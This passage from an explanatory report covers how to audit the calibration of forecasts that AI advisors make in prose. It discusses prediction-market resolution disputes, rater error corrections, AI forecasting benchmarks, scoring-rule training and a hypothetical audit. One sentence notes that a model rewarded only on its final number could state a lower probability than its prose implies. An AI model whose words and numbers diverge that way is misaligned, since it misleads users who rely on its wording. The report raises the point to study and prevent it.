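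The vote was "yes", which at one point had 99% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). The losing side also objected to the date. The formal signing took place on 17 June, two days after the deadline of one of the main markets, as NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) reports. The rule had addressed the most important word, "permanent", but a deal can include a promise of permanent peace and leave the terms to be settled later. There would have been less to argue about if the rule had named the document that raters should read and specified whether an announcement counted or only a signature.

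The voting system is a poor model for an audit. A vote's weight depends on how many tokens the voter holds. NEWSru.co.il describes at least three accounts that had bet on "yes" and also voted for it. Voters on the winning side receive some of the losing side's tokens, according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*. This transfer is meant to reward honesty, but it also rewards guessing how others will vote. Outcome raters should have no stake in the result and should get nothing for agreeing with one another.

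Deadlines can cause disputes even when the event is clear. Traders bet more than $115 million on whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February 2026, then argued over the timeline of the attack that killed him, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026). The market relied on "a consensus of credible reporting", and DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes a dispute over whether the reports published that day amounted to one. Resolution criteria should therefore set one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. If the exact time of an event is unknown, an auditor can use the date of the first web report that meets the rule, as *Whether Is Not When* does. The settlement date is less suitable because it depends on how long settlement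 takes.

Two careful organisations can also resolve the same event differently. After Cardi B danced on stage at the Super Bowl, Polymarket counted this as a "performance", while Kalshi essentially gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). An advisor who had forecast a performance would have been right under Polymarket's decision and unscored under Kalshi's.

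### Why the criteria must come before the outcome

Kalshi also changed its wording after Khamenei's death. InGame reports that the company first said it would settle its market at the last price before "confirmed reporting of death". That price would have included the jump while the death was still a rumour. Kalshi later called this wording "grammatically ambiguous" and said it would use the last price before the death itself. By then, people could work out who would gain from each version.

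An auditor who already knows the outcomes can affect the result by choosing how to interpret each forecast. Suppose 100 forecasts say "likely", and each has two defensible criteria for whether it came true. Fifty came true under both criteria, 30 under neither, and 20 under only one. By choosing criteria case by case, the auditor could report any frequency from 50% to 70% and defend every choice. Even an honest auditor could do this, because hindsight can make the interpretation that fits the events seem the natural one.

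The auditor can write the criteria for a new forecast on the day it appears. Criteria for an old forecast should come from someone who does not know what happened, or from a language model that cannot search the web and whose training data ended before the forecast was made. Hiding the probability phrase from whoever writes the criteria is also sensible, because someone who sees "almost certain" may write an easier criterion than someone who sees "might".

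Even good criteria can fail to cover what happens. At the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, the organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but Polymarket's system could mark only one outcome as true, as *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes. If a rule needs an addition after the event, someone who has not seen the forecasts should write the addition.

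### Rules for hard cases

Some forecasts have no deadline, such as "the government will probably fall". Almost every government falls eventually, so the auditor has to set a deadline. The deadline affects the probability. If an author means a 70% chance over two years and the risk is constant, the chance in the first six months is 26%. Lehner and colleagues therefore told readers the deadline they had added and asked for the probability over that period. An auditor should take the period from the context where possible and otherwise use one default for all forecasts.

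If a forecast gives no deadline, assigning it a short default one will make forecasts about slow institutions look overconfident. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found that when a large institution announces a plan, it almost never acts on it within three months.

A conditional forecast, such as "if oil prices jump, the bank will probably hold rates", needs criteria for both the condition and the event. The auditor should score it only if the condition is met. Counting an unmet condition as a success would let an advisor improve its record with forecasts whose conditions never occur. Unstated conditions should not excuse a failure. The Canadian and American audits excluded conditional forecasts, which is simpler but would discard a lot of an AI advisor's output, since much advice is conditional.

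When a sentence predicts several events, as in "inflation will fall and the bank will cut rates", the auditor should usually split it and get a separate probability for each part. If the two events were independent, an author who gives each an 80% chance would give both together only 64%. If the point of the sentence is that both will happen, the auditor should keep it whole. The auditor should treat the parts of a split sentence as one cluster when calculating the margin of error.

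When a forecast is negated, as in "the bank is unlikely to cut rates", the criteria should describe the cut, and the forecast should be converted to a low probability of a cut. Raters then cannot tell whether the forecast called the cut likely or unlikely, and the measured discrimination no longer depends on how often an author writes "will not".

The auditor also needs a rule for deciding that something did *not* happen. Bosse and colleagues note that a lack of reports is good evidence that the US did not attack Greenland, since everyone would hear about an attack, but poor evidence that the US Treasury did not add five names to a sanctions list. The criteria for an obscure event should name the record in which it would appear, and raters should check that record.

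A forecast can change what happens. A warning of a bank run, for example, may cause one. Raters should still record what happened, because asking them what would have happened without the forecast would allow any warning that didn't come true to count as a success. The auditor can mark the forecasts that influential people probably saw and report the calibration of those forecasts separately.

No evidence could settle a claim such as "history will judge the reform a mistake". An auditor should leave such claims unscored but report how many there were. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose testing forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments about questions that cannot be scored objectively. The resulting score measures knowledge of other people's opinions, so it should not be included in a calibration figure.

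### Correcting for raters' mistakes

Outcome raters make mistakes even when the criteria are good, and the rate at which they agree gives an estimate of how often. Suppose two raters are each correct with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree if both are right, which has probability a², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)². This gives

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

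and, solving for a,

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))/2

The American raters agreed 79% of the time when both gave an answer, so each was right about 88% of the time.

The same accuracy determines how far mistakes pull observed frequencies towards 50%. If events truly happen with frequency t, raters correctly record a share a of them. They also wrongly record a share 1 − a of the events that did not happen, so

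observed frequency = ta + (1 − t)(1 − a)

If 75% of forecasts come true and raters are 90% accurate, the raters would mark 70% as true, 67.5% correctly and 2.5% by mistake. A perfectly calibrated advisor would therefore look overconfident by five points. The error is larger for more confident forecasts. Perfectly calibrated 90% forecasts would seem to come true 82% of the time, and their average Brier score would rise from 0.09 to about 0.15.

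Reversing the formula recovers the true rate:

t = (observed frequency + a − 1)/(2a − 1)

In the fourteen documents, events forecast at 90% were judged to have happened 80% of the time. If a single rater with 88% accuracy had judged every event, the corrected figure would be 90%. Lehner and colleagues got 84% because they made a smaller correction where two raters agreed. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives two agreeing raters a 98% chance of being right.

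The correction assumes that raters are equally accurate and that they miss real events as often as they report false ones. But raters are probably more likely to overlook an obscure event than to invent one. If they miss a fifth of real events and never invent any, they will record a true rate of 75% as 60%, and the correction will not recover the true rate.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, especially when the raters are language models. Kota had three models judge 1,189 questions from Kalshi. Two of them were each right about 82% of the time, but when one was wrong, the other was usually wrong too. Going by the published figures, they agreed on about 88% of the questions, and the formula would give an accuracy of 93%. It is safer to measure accuracy directly by having a careful person check a random sample.

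### Language models as extractors, writers and raters

A language model can do much of the work of finding forecasts in a text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces *Claimify*, a system that extracts claims for fact-checking. The source text supported 99% of the claims it extracted, but that figure does not measure how many claims it missed. *Claimify* also identifies passages that have several plausible meanings even in context, which is close to an automated clairvoyance test. A fact-checking tool looks for claims that someone can verify now, so an auditor should check by hand whether it skips forecasts.

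Models can also write resolution criteria. Bosse and colleagues used models that search the web to turn news articles and company analyses into 14,073 forecasting questions. Other models checked each question for quality and ambiguity and judged whether a model could resolve it. Filtering on these checks and removing duplicates left 1,499 questions. Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of them and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

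An expert also resolved 100 of the questions carefully and found three that had no valid answer, all because the specified source had not published the data. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions would need cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. The interval around their estimate runs from 1% to 8%, so the advantage is uncertain. Their system could also discard nine questions in ten, but an auditor who did the same with an advisor's forecasts would score only the clearest ones.

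The same study tested how well models judge outcomes. Three copies of a web-searching agent based on Gemini 3 Pro judged each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave another opinion when the copies disagreed. The expert checked 100 questions and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions that the models should have cancelled. The researchers estimate an error rate of about 5%. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, or about 22 hours in total.

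Kota's models did worse. The best combination was 83% accurate, while answering "no" every time would have scored 59%. The models were smaller and could not run their own searches, so each received the same ten or fewer sources from a single search. For a question about whether the S&P 500 would pass a certain level, all the sources were old forecasts, and the three models wrongly concluded that it had not.

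Agreement between models still helps separate easy questions from hard ones. Kota's three models agreed with high average confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 98% of those. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. An auditor could accept the models' answers in the confident, unanimous cases and give the rest to people.

Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and answer again, and accuracy was only 76%. Kota attributes this seven-point drop to confident models persuading others to change correct answers. But the published counts show 45 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a difference far too small to explain the drop. The models' answers must have been worse before the debate began, perhaps because the prompts differed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether debate itself is harmful.

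Extra context can also lead a model to resolve the wrong event. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked models whether "MATS applications" would open in March. One model correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme, but after reading news snippets it switched to the Mid-America Trucking Show. This was a forecasting test, but an outcome rater could easily make the same mistake, so criteria should give names in full.

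For loosely worded forecasts, the most worrying weakness is that models rarely label a question unanswerable. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, the Gemini agents would have cancelled none of the 1,499 questions and the whole system cancelled five, although the expert's sample suggests that dozens should have been cancelled. Both studies used questions with written criteria, and error rates will probably be higher for events described in an author's original words. An auditor should therefore include some deliberately unanswerable events to test whether the model identifies them.

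### What to do with unclear outcomes

Some outcomes will stay unclear no matter who judges them. The auditor can drop these forecasts, as Kalshi in effect did with its refunds, or give partial credit, as Mandel and Barnes did with their intermediate outcome codes. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), which proposes automated track records for public figures, suggests taking a weighted average across plausible interpretations.

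Suppose a forecast has two equally plausible interpretations, and the event happened under only one. The table shows the resulting Brier scores.

| Treatment | Forecast of 90% | Forecast of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the forecast | None | None |
| Partial credit, with the outcome coded 0.5 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average the scores for both interpretations | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Partial credit gives the 50% forecast a perfect score. An advisor could therefore do very well by writing "it could go either way" about events so vague that they always half happen. Averaging removes this reward. If w is the total weight of the interpretations under which the event happened, and f is the forecast, the average score is

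w(1 − f)² + (1 − w)f² = (f − w)² + w(1 − w)

The first part is the partial-credit score, and the second is a penalty for ambiguity that does not depend on the forecast probability. Both treatments therefore give the same ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions with the same wording. The rankings can differ when each forecaster chooses its own wording, as is usual with prose.

Partial credit makes more sense when the outcome itself is ambiguous than when only the wording is. The shared chess title, for example, was half a victory for each player in a market that allowed only one winner. Even then, it would be better to write a rule for ties in advance.

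The weights used in averaging are subjective, so the auditor should fix them before the outcome is known, perhaps using the share of readers who chose each interpretation. The probability may also depend on the interpretation. A reader might give a 75% chance to the recall of an ambassador and 10% to a war, although both count as "escalation". In that case, readers should give a probability for each interpretation, and the auditor should score each one before averaging the scores.

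Dropping unclear cases is the simplest way to handle them and the easiest to abuse, because people may be more likely to dispute what a forecast meant when it failed. An auditor who drops them should at least report how much they could change the result. If 60 of 100 events forecast as "likely" happened, 20 did not and 20 were unclear, dropping the unclear ones gives a frequency of 75%. The true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and collecting more forecasts of the same kind will not narrow that range.

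## What the live record of AI forecasters shows about prose

Forecasting tournaments avoid most of the trouble with loosely worded forecasts, because the organisers write the questions and every competitor answers with numbers. The best AI systems now perform about as well in these tournaments as very skilled human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters on its benchmark.

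ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Half come from data series, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will rise over a year, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A comparison of the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The difference between them was therefore not statistically significant, though this does not show that they are equal.

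The human forecasts also date from 2024, and the AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on an adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them.

Metaculus compares bots and people on the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The points come from the logarithmic score, so a one-point lead on a yes-or-no question means roughly that a team gave the actual outcome a probability 1% higher, such as 50.5% instead of 50%. The near-tie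 holds only for the best bots, since a team of all 274 trailed by 12 points.

### Calibration behind the rankings

Forecasters with similar accuracy can have quite different calibration. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) followed four AI agents through 104 football matches. The agents made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

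The headline results are of little use for judging calibration. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement covers only accuracy. Metaculus's spring 2026 comparison with professionals included 63 yes-or-no questions, or about six for each ten-point range of probability, which is too few for a useful calibration curve.

Larger sets of questions suggest overconfidence. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from 2024. Most were reasonably calibrated when they gave probabilities below 10%, but overconfident about events they thought likely. GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated up to about 70%, but events to which it gave higher probabilities happened much less often than it forecast. These models are old, but de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, still finds current forecasting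 agents sometimes too confident in their reasoning. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes a forecasting agent.

Metaculus also recalibrated its bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments, which lowered their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, its review of the field. The method, Platt scaling, multiplies the log odds of each forecast by one constant and adds another. It is close to the formula Mandel and Barnes fitted to the Canadian forecasts. Because recalibration can remove no more than the calibration error, the bots' average calibration error must have been at least 0.016, similar to that of the Canadian analysts.

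According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots now make such a correction, combine several forecasts, and cap extreme probabilities. The correction comes after the model has finished writing, so the prose doesn't reflect it. Suppose a model writes "a rate cut is very likely" and gives 92%, and the surrounding software lowers this to 84%. The tournament scores the 84%, but someone using the same model in a chat would see only "very likely".

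Good average calibration can also hide an error that all forecasters share on one subject. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One surprise at 5% is weak evidence of poor calibration, but underestimating progress every year suggests a shared error.

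### What the forecasters receive

Metaculus publishes the prompt for its own fairly simple bots. The prompt includes the question, some background, the resolution criteria, the date and many paragraphs of recent news. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. The prompt also states that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, and requires a last line in the form "Probability: ZZ%". It presents the task as a job interview and does not mention scoring, but the people who enter bots know the scoring rule and can design for it.

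A chat user might ask, "Will there be a ceasefire in Ukraine this winter?" *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) includes a tournament-style version of this question. It requires a written agreement, signed by both governments by 28 February 2026, and excludes informal understandings and one-sided pauses. A model could reasonably think an informal pause is much more likely than a signed agreement. If it tells the chat user that a ceasefire is "possible" and gives the formal question 6%, the two answers may be about different events.

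According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the strongest systems also usually run a frontier model inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process. GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring tournament, runs several research services in parallel and combines multiple forecasts, according to its maker. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that the best scaffolds add 5 to 11 points per question, equal to about nine months of progress in the underlying models and far more than the 0.26 points between the professionals and the best bots. Alexander puts ordinary chat models about six months behind the specialised systems and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026, so this gap may close soon.

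On ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, competitors also see the market's own forecast, because the prompt includes the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much this helps. The table gives the results as difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, converted from ForecastBench's 100-point index.

| Forecast on market questions | Approximate Brier score |
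|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 0.055 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.060 |
| The price in the prompt, copied exactly | 0.085 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 0.102 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 0.235 |
| 50% for every question | 0.25 |

Without the price, the benchmark's own models did little better than a constant forecast of 50%. These models had no news or search tools, and the figures are medians over 30 paired runs, so the results may understate how well the newest assistants can forecast.

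Dominus also finds that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for multiple tests. The test uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price the entries were given, which was ten days older. Three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard still did no better than copying the older price.

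A chat assistant that can search the web may find such prices, but only for events that people bet on. Good Judgment describes a test by the Financial Times in which an AI system matched the market on US interest rate decisions. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". There is no market on whether a user's building project will finish by June. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that none of the papers it reviews tests forecasts that use an organisation's private information to predict its internal affairs.

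An advisor that wrote "likely" instead of giving its number could lose more accuracy than the difference between the two best forecasters in the table. Cassi leads the superforecasters by about 0.005 in Brier score, and readers' disagreement about "likely" in Kucharski's survey would add roughly twice that to a forecaster's score.

### How the form of the request changes the forecast

Lu tested directly whether the form of the request matters. Each model answered the same questions from the same news articles under two prompts. One asked for a probability, and the other asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event. Some earlier researchers had suggested that asking a model for fiction elicits knowledge that other prompts do not.

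On the main set of 334 questions, 11 of the 12 models did worse with the script. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 0.135 to 0.199, which erased more than half of its advantage over always forecasting 50%. The model also did worse with the script on another 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news as each question opened, but its score rose only from 0.138 to 0.154.

The script also changed calibration, in different directions for different models. Two versions of Claude Sonnet became very underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a correction for a model's bias under one kind of prompt will work under another.

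The experiment still does not closely resemble an ordinary chat. Lu specified in the prompt that the two experts are never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the experts regretted a bad forecast. Few users ask for advice that way, and the test scored the probability in the script rather than how a reader would understand the dialogue. The experiment shows that a model's forecasts can depend on the form of the request, but it does not show whether an ordinary prose answer is better or worse than a direct number.

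*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) used a simpler test, giving models 3,000 Polymarket questions without any news or market data. This is closer to how people casually ask for a forecast, but the models still had to give a probability.

The type of question also matters. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones and seemed to misunderstand the concept. This matters for auditing an advisor because so much advice is conditional. Experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement, and the institute is preparing a new test.

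### Training on a scoring rule

Developers can train a model to forecast by rewarding it with a proper score. Every such score rewards honesty, so in theory the choice of score should not matter. Turtel and colleagues tested this by training versions of one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five scores. They trained each version on 7,076 questions drawn from past news, then tested it on 965 new ones.

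| Score used in training | Brier score | Average calibration gap | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses those near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

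Training improved the Brier score under every rule. Under four of the five rules, the calibration gap fell by about half or more, while discrimination improved only slightly. Always giving the base rate of 28.5% would have produced a Brier score of 0.204.

The threshold scores described earlier may explain why Beta(8,8) did worst. A proper score for exact probabilities combines threshold scores across the range from 0 to 1, and the choice of score sets their weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Beta(8,8) puts nearly all the weight near 50%, so a model gains almost nothing from learning to say 5% instead of 15%, a distinction that matters on questions where most events do not happen. The differences among the other rules are less certain, because the main comparison trained only one model per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier versions,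 small differences in overall performance varied between runs.

The reward depended only on the final number, so a model could learn to answer 80% instead of 90% while still writing "almost certainly" in its reasoning. Band and colleagues avoided this by rewarding their model according to the probabilities that a reader took from its text.

The scoring rule also affected how much the models wrote. Answers from the Beta(8,8) version were about seven times as long as those from the spherical version, although neither rule rewards length. If users saw that reasoning, its length alone might change how much they trusted the forecast, as it did in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

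### Records of forecasts made in prose

*AI forecasting in 2026* draws on 11 Metaculus analyses and about 80 outside papers, blogs and benchmarks. It mentions no audit of the forecasts that a deployed assistant makes in ordinary prose, though it may omit one because it is mainly for people who build forecasting bots. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments cannot substitute for such an audit, because they score only the numbers that competitors submit.

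Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) provides some material for an audit. It archives probabilities from three specialised forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, with the reasoning each gave, and tracks which questions have resolved. A researcher could remove the numbers from the reasoning, ask readers what probability they infer, and score both the inferred and the original probabilities against the outcomes. The difference in scores would show how much accuracy the prose loses. However, these systems were explaining a forecast on a defined question, so their prose is probably more careful than a chat answer.

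People who track public figures' predictions have to work with prose, because many of those predictions have no number. AI Forecast Ledger follows named forecasters' claims about AI. It links news items to the claims they bear on, quotes a source for each, and archives a copy so that later edits to a web page cannot change the evidence. It keeps these news items separate from its graded results.

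Other developers are using language models to automate parts of an earlier report that scored the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They announced promising preliminary results but gave no accuracy figures. A model trained on text about later events may classify a vague 1960s sentence about "thinking machines in the home" as a forecast of the personal computer, when a reader at the time would have pictured a robot.

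## How to audit an AI advisor's prose forecasts

Suppose a consumer organisation audits an AI assistant that answers questions about household finances. The assistant tells people that mortgage rates are "likely" to fall, that a lender "could" withdraw an offer, and that a new property tax is "very unlikely" this year. The organisation should make most of its decisions about the audit before anyone knows the outcomes, because almost any choice made afterwards could bias the result.

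### From saved answers to a score

The audit starts with a log, which should include the date of each answer, the user's question, the full reply, the model version, the developer's standing instructions to the model and any web pages the model retrieved. Auditors need the date to distinguish a forecast from a report of something that had already happened. They need the version number because the errors of different versions can cancel out when their forecasts are pooled. Suppose events called "likely" happen 82% of the time for one version and 58% for the next. If the log has equal numbers of these forecasts from each, the combined rate is 70%, and an auditor who reads "likely" as 70% would find a perfect calibration that neither version has.

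The auditor next samples answers at random, whether or not their forecasts came true. A sample drawn from complaints and screenshots would make almost any advisor look overconfident, because people mostly share forecasts that failed. If a phrase such as "almost certain" is too rare to judge, the auditor can draw extra answers that contain it, as long as they give those answers less weight in the overall Brier score. Sampling also limits the cost. Forethought estimated in 2025 that evaluating one claim might take a model thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and that assessing one person's track record might cost from cents to hundreds of dollars.

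In the invented audit, 5,000 sampled answers contain 2,000 forecasts about different events. A person or a language model has to extract every forecast from each answer, because picking only the clear ones would test only the assistant's best writing. Of these forecasts, 1,400 contain a phrase the auditor can code. The other 600 use words such as "could" or only imply a likelihood, and the auditor keeps them in the total.

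Before looking up any outcome, the auditor decides how to convert words into probabilities, writes the resolution criteria and gives a copy of both to somebody outside the audit. This prevents the auditor from trying several lexicons and keeping the one with the most striking result. The organisation registers three readings of "likely". The developer's instructions to the model define the word as 70%, the American intelligence lexicon gives 55% to 80%, and surveyed users of the assistant take it to mean 66% on average. The users give their readings without first making their own forecasts, because those could affect the readings.

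Outcome raters then receive the events and the criteria, but not the assistant's answers, so a confident forecast cannot sway them. They settle 1,100 of the 1,400 events and mark the other 300 unclear. Models will probably do much of the rating, and people can check a random sample to correct the overall estimate. If a model marks 70% of all events as having happened, and people checking the sample find a rate three points higher than the model did on the same events, the corrected estimate is 73%.

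*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of language models as raters, describes a problem with a more elaborate version of this correction, which also uses the human answers to recalibrate the model's ratings. Using the same answers for both steps makes the correction zero, because the recalibrated ratings already match those answers on average. The researchers therefore split the human-labelled sample into five parts and measured the remaining error on each part with a recalibration fitted to the other four.

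The auditor should score the 1,100 settled forecasts for discrimination as well as calibration, and score a simple baseline on the same events. Otherwise, an assistant that gave the base rate every time would pass.

The published results should begin with coverage, the share of forecasts the auditor could score. Here that share was 55%, and a calibration curve alone would not show that the rest were left out. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which compares models' stated confidence with their exam results, left models with less than 80% valid answers out of some calibration comparisons but still listed them elsewhere with a mark. It also hid points based on fewer than 20 answers in one set of calibration plots. A valid answer in that study only had to be in the right format, so 80% may be too strict for prose, but an auditor can likewise set a minimum in advance.

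### What the audit finds about "likely"

The assistant called 300 of the settled events "likely", and 246 of them happened. That is 82%, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

| Meaning of "likely" | Gap from the observed 82% | Added to the Brier score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, the developer's definition | 12 points | 0.014 | Underconfident |
| 55–80%, the American lexicon | 2 points above the range | Not applicable | No clear miscalibration |
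| 66%, the users' average reading | 16 points | 0.026 | Users expect these events too rarely |

The developer's definition is the right standard for checking whether the model follows its instructions, but the users' reading shows how a forecast can lead to bad decisions. A borrower might wait for a cheaper mortgage only if rates had at least a 75% chance of falling. If the model says a fall is "likely", the borrower would read that as 66% and sign now, although events the model calls "likely" happen about 82% of the time.

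The 4-point margin assumes independent events. If the forecasts came in clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the margin would widen to about 7 points, and the long-run rate could be anywhere from 75% to 89%, which is still above both 70% and 66%.

The comparison with the American lexicon is less robust. If raters are right 95% of the time and err equally in both directions, an observed rate of 82% implies a true rate of about 86%. The interval then runs from 81% to 90% and no longer overlaps the lexicon's range, unless the auditor also allows for clustering. An auditor should give little weight to a two-point gap in either direction.

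Unclear outcomes are a greater threat. Suppose 80 of the 300 unclear forecasts also said "likely". The frequency over all 380 "likely" forecasts would be 86% if all 80 came true and 65% if none did. The assistant is underconfident by the developer's definition only if more than 20 of the 80 came true. That seems a fairly safe assumption, but the auditor should publish the figure so that readers can judge it.

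### Complications peculiar to AI

Developers may replace a model within months, so few people may still be using it when its two-year forecasts can be scored. Scoring only the forecasts that have resolved so far gives an earlier but biased result. For example, an assistant might call 100 events likely to happen within a year, of which 60 do, spread evenly over the year. After six months, 30 have happened and the other 70 still have time left, so every resolved forecast looks correct. An auditor should therefore wait for each forecast's deadline before scoring it, even if the event happens early, and should report short and long forecasts separately.

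While the old version is still available, the auditor can put the same questions to both versions. If both versions use similar phrases for the same events, the old version's record is some guide to the new one. Otherwise, the new version needs its own audit.

Comparing a model with human forecasters gives a faster but weaker check. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave small open models forecasting questions from Metaculus, with and without a relevant news item, and compared how much each model and the human crowd changed their forecasts. The models often moved in the right direction, but much too little. An auditor could run this test in the first week of a new version because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. However, it measures agreement with a crowd that may be wrong, and no crowd forecast exists for most questions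 people ask an assistant. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so current assistants may react to news differently.

Thousands of users may ask about the same interest rate decision and receive the same forecast. Leaving 200 extra copies of one "likely" forecast in the sample would have made the observed frequency for the word 89% if the bank cut rates and 49% if it did not. The auditor should therefore count each event once when judging the assistant's forecasting. The auditor can also publish a second figure weighted by users to help judge harm, because a bad forecast that reaches 10,000 people can do more damage than one that reaches ten. A few popular events may dominate this second figure.

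Users who ask the same question may also get different answers. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested whether models could forecast the completion of late-stage cancer trials. Repeated runs typically moved a forecast by about 2 percentage points, which would barely affect a Brier score but could turn "likely" into "very likely" in prose. But a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek jumped between 0% and 100% on 21% of the 150 trials for which the researchers ran the forecast six times.

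The auditor should score the answers that users received rather than an average of several runs. If half the users hear 90% and half hear 50%, scoring the average of 70% would understate their mean Brier score by 0.04. The auditor can still repeat runs on a small set of questions to measure how much the answers vary.

The user's wording can influence the forecast too. Someone who asks "Rates will fall, won't they?" may get a more confident answer than someone who asks what rates will do. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) instructed models not to let the facts in an answer depend on how the user phrases the question. Forethought suggests testing for this by reversing the user's stated view and changing nothing else in the question. An auditor can also ask about the opposite event in a new conversation. If the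 assistant calls it "likely" that rates will fall and also "likely" that they will not, at least one answer is wrong.

The subject of a forecast can also affect its wording. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave models known probabilities to describe, and how well most models matched phrases to numbers depended partly on the subject, such as floods, cancer or restaurants. GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected. An auditor may therefore learn little about an assistant's medical advice from auditing its mortgage advice.

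Outside auditors usually cannot read private conversations. A developer could extract the forecasts and release them without personal details, but it could also leave out the embarrassing ones. One safeguard is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited or deleted an entry. An independent inspector could later check the released forecasts against the log, although the fingerprint doesn't guarantee that the log was complete when the fingerprint was published.

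Users could donate their conversations to auditors, but they might mostly donate those that went badly. Auditors can also ask the assistant their own questions. This protects users' privacy, but the questions may not reflect how people really use the assistant. For many private forecasts, such as whether a landlord will renew a lease, only the user learns the outcome. A follow-up survey could collect some of these outcomes, but disappointed users may be more likely to reply.

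The reader of a chatbot's forecast is often the person best placed to change the outcome. Suppose an assistant warns 100 users that they will very likely miss a payment, and 80 of them would miss one without the warning. Half the users act on the warning and halve their risk. Of the 50 who do nothing, 40 miss a payment, and of the 50 who act, 20 do. In total 60 users miss a payment instead of 80, so sound warnings look overconfident by 20 points.

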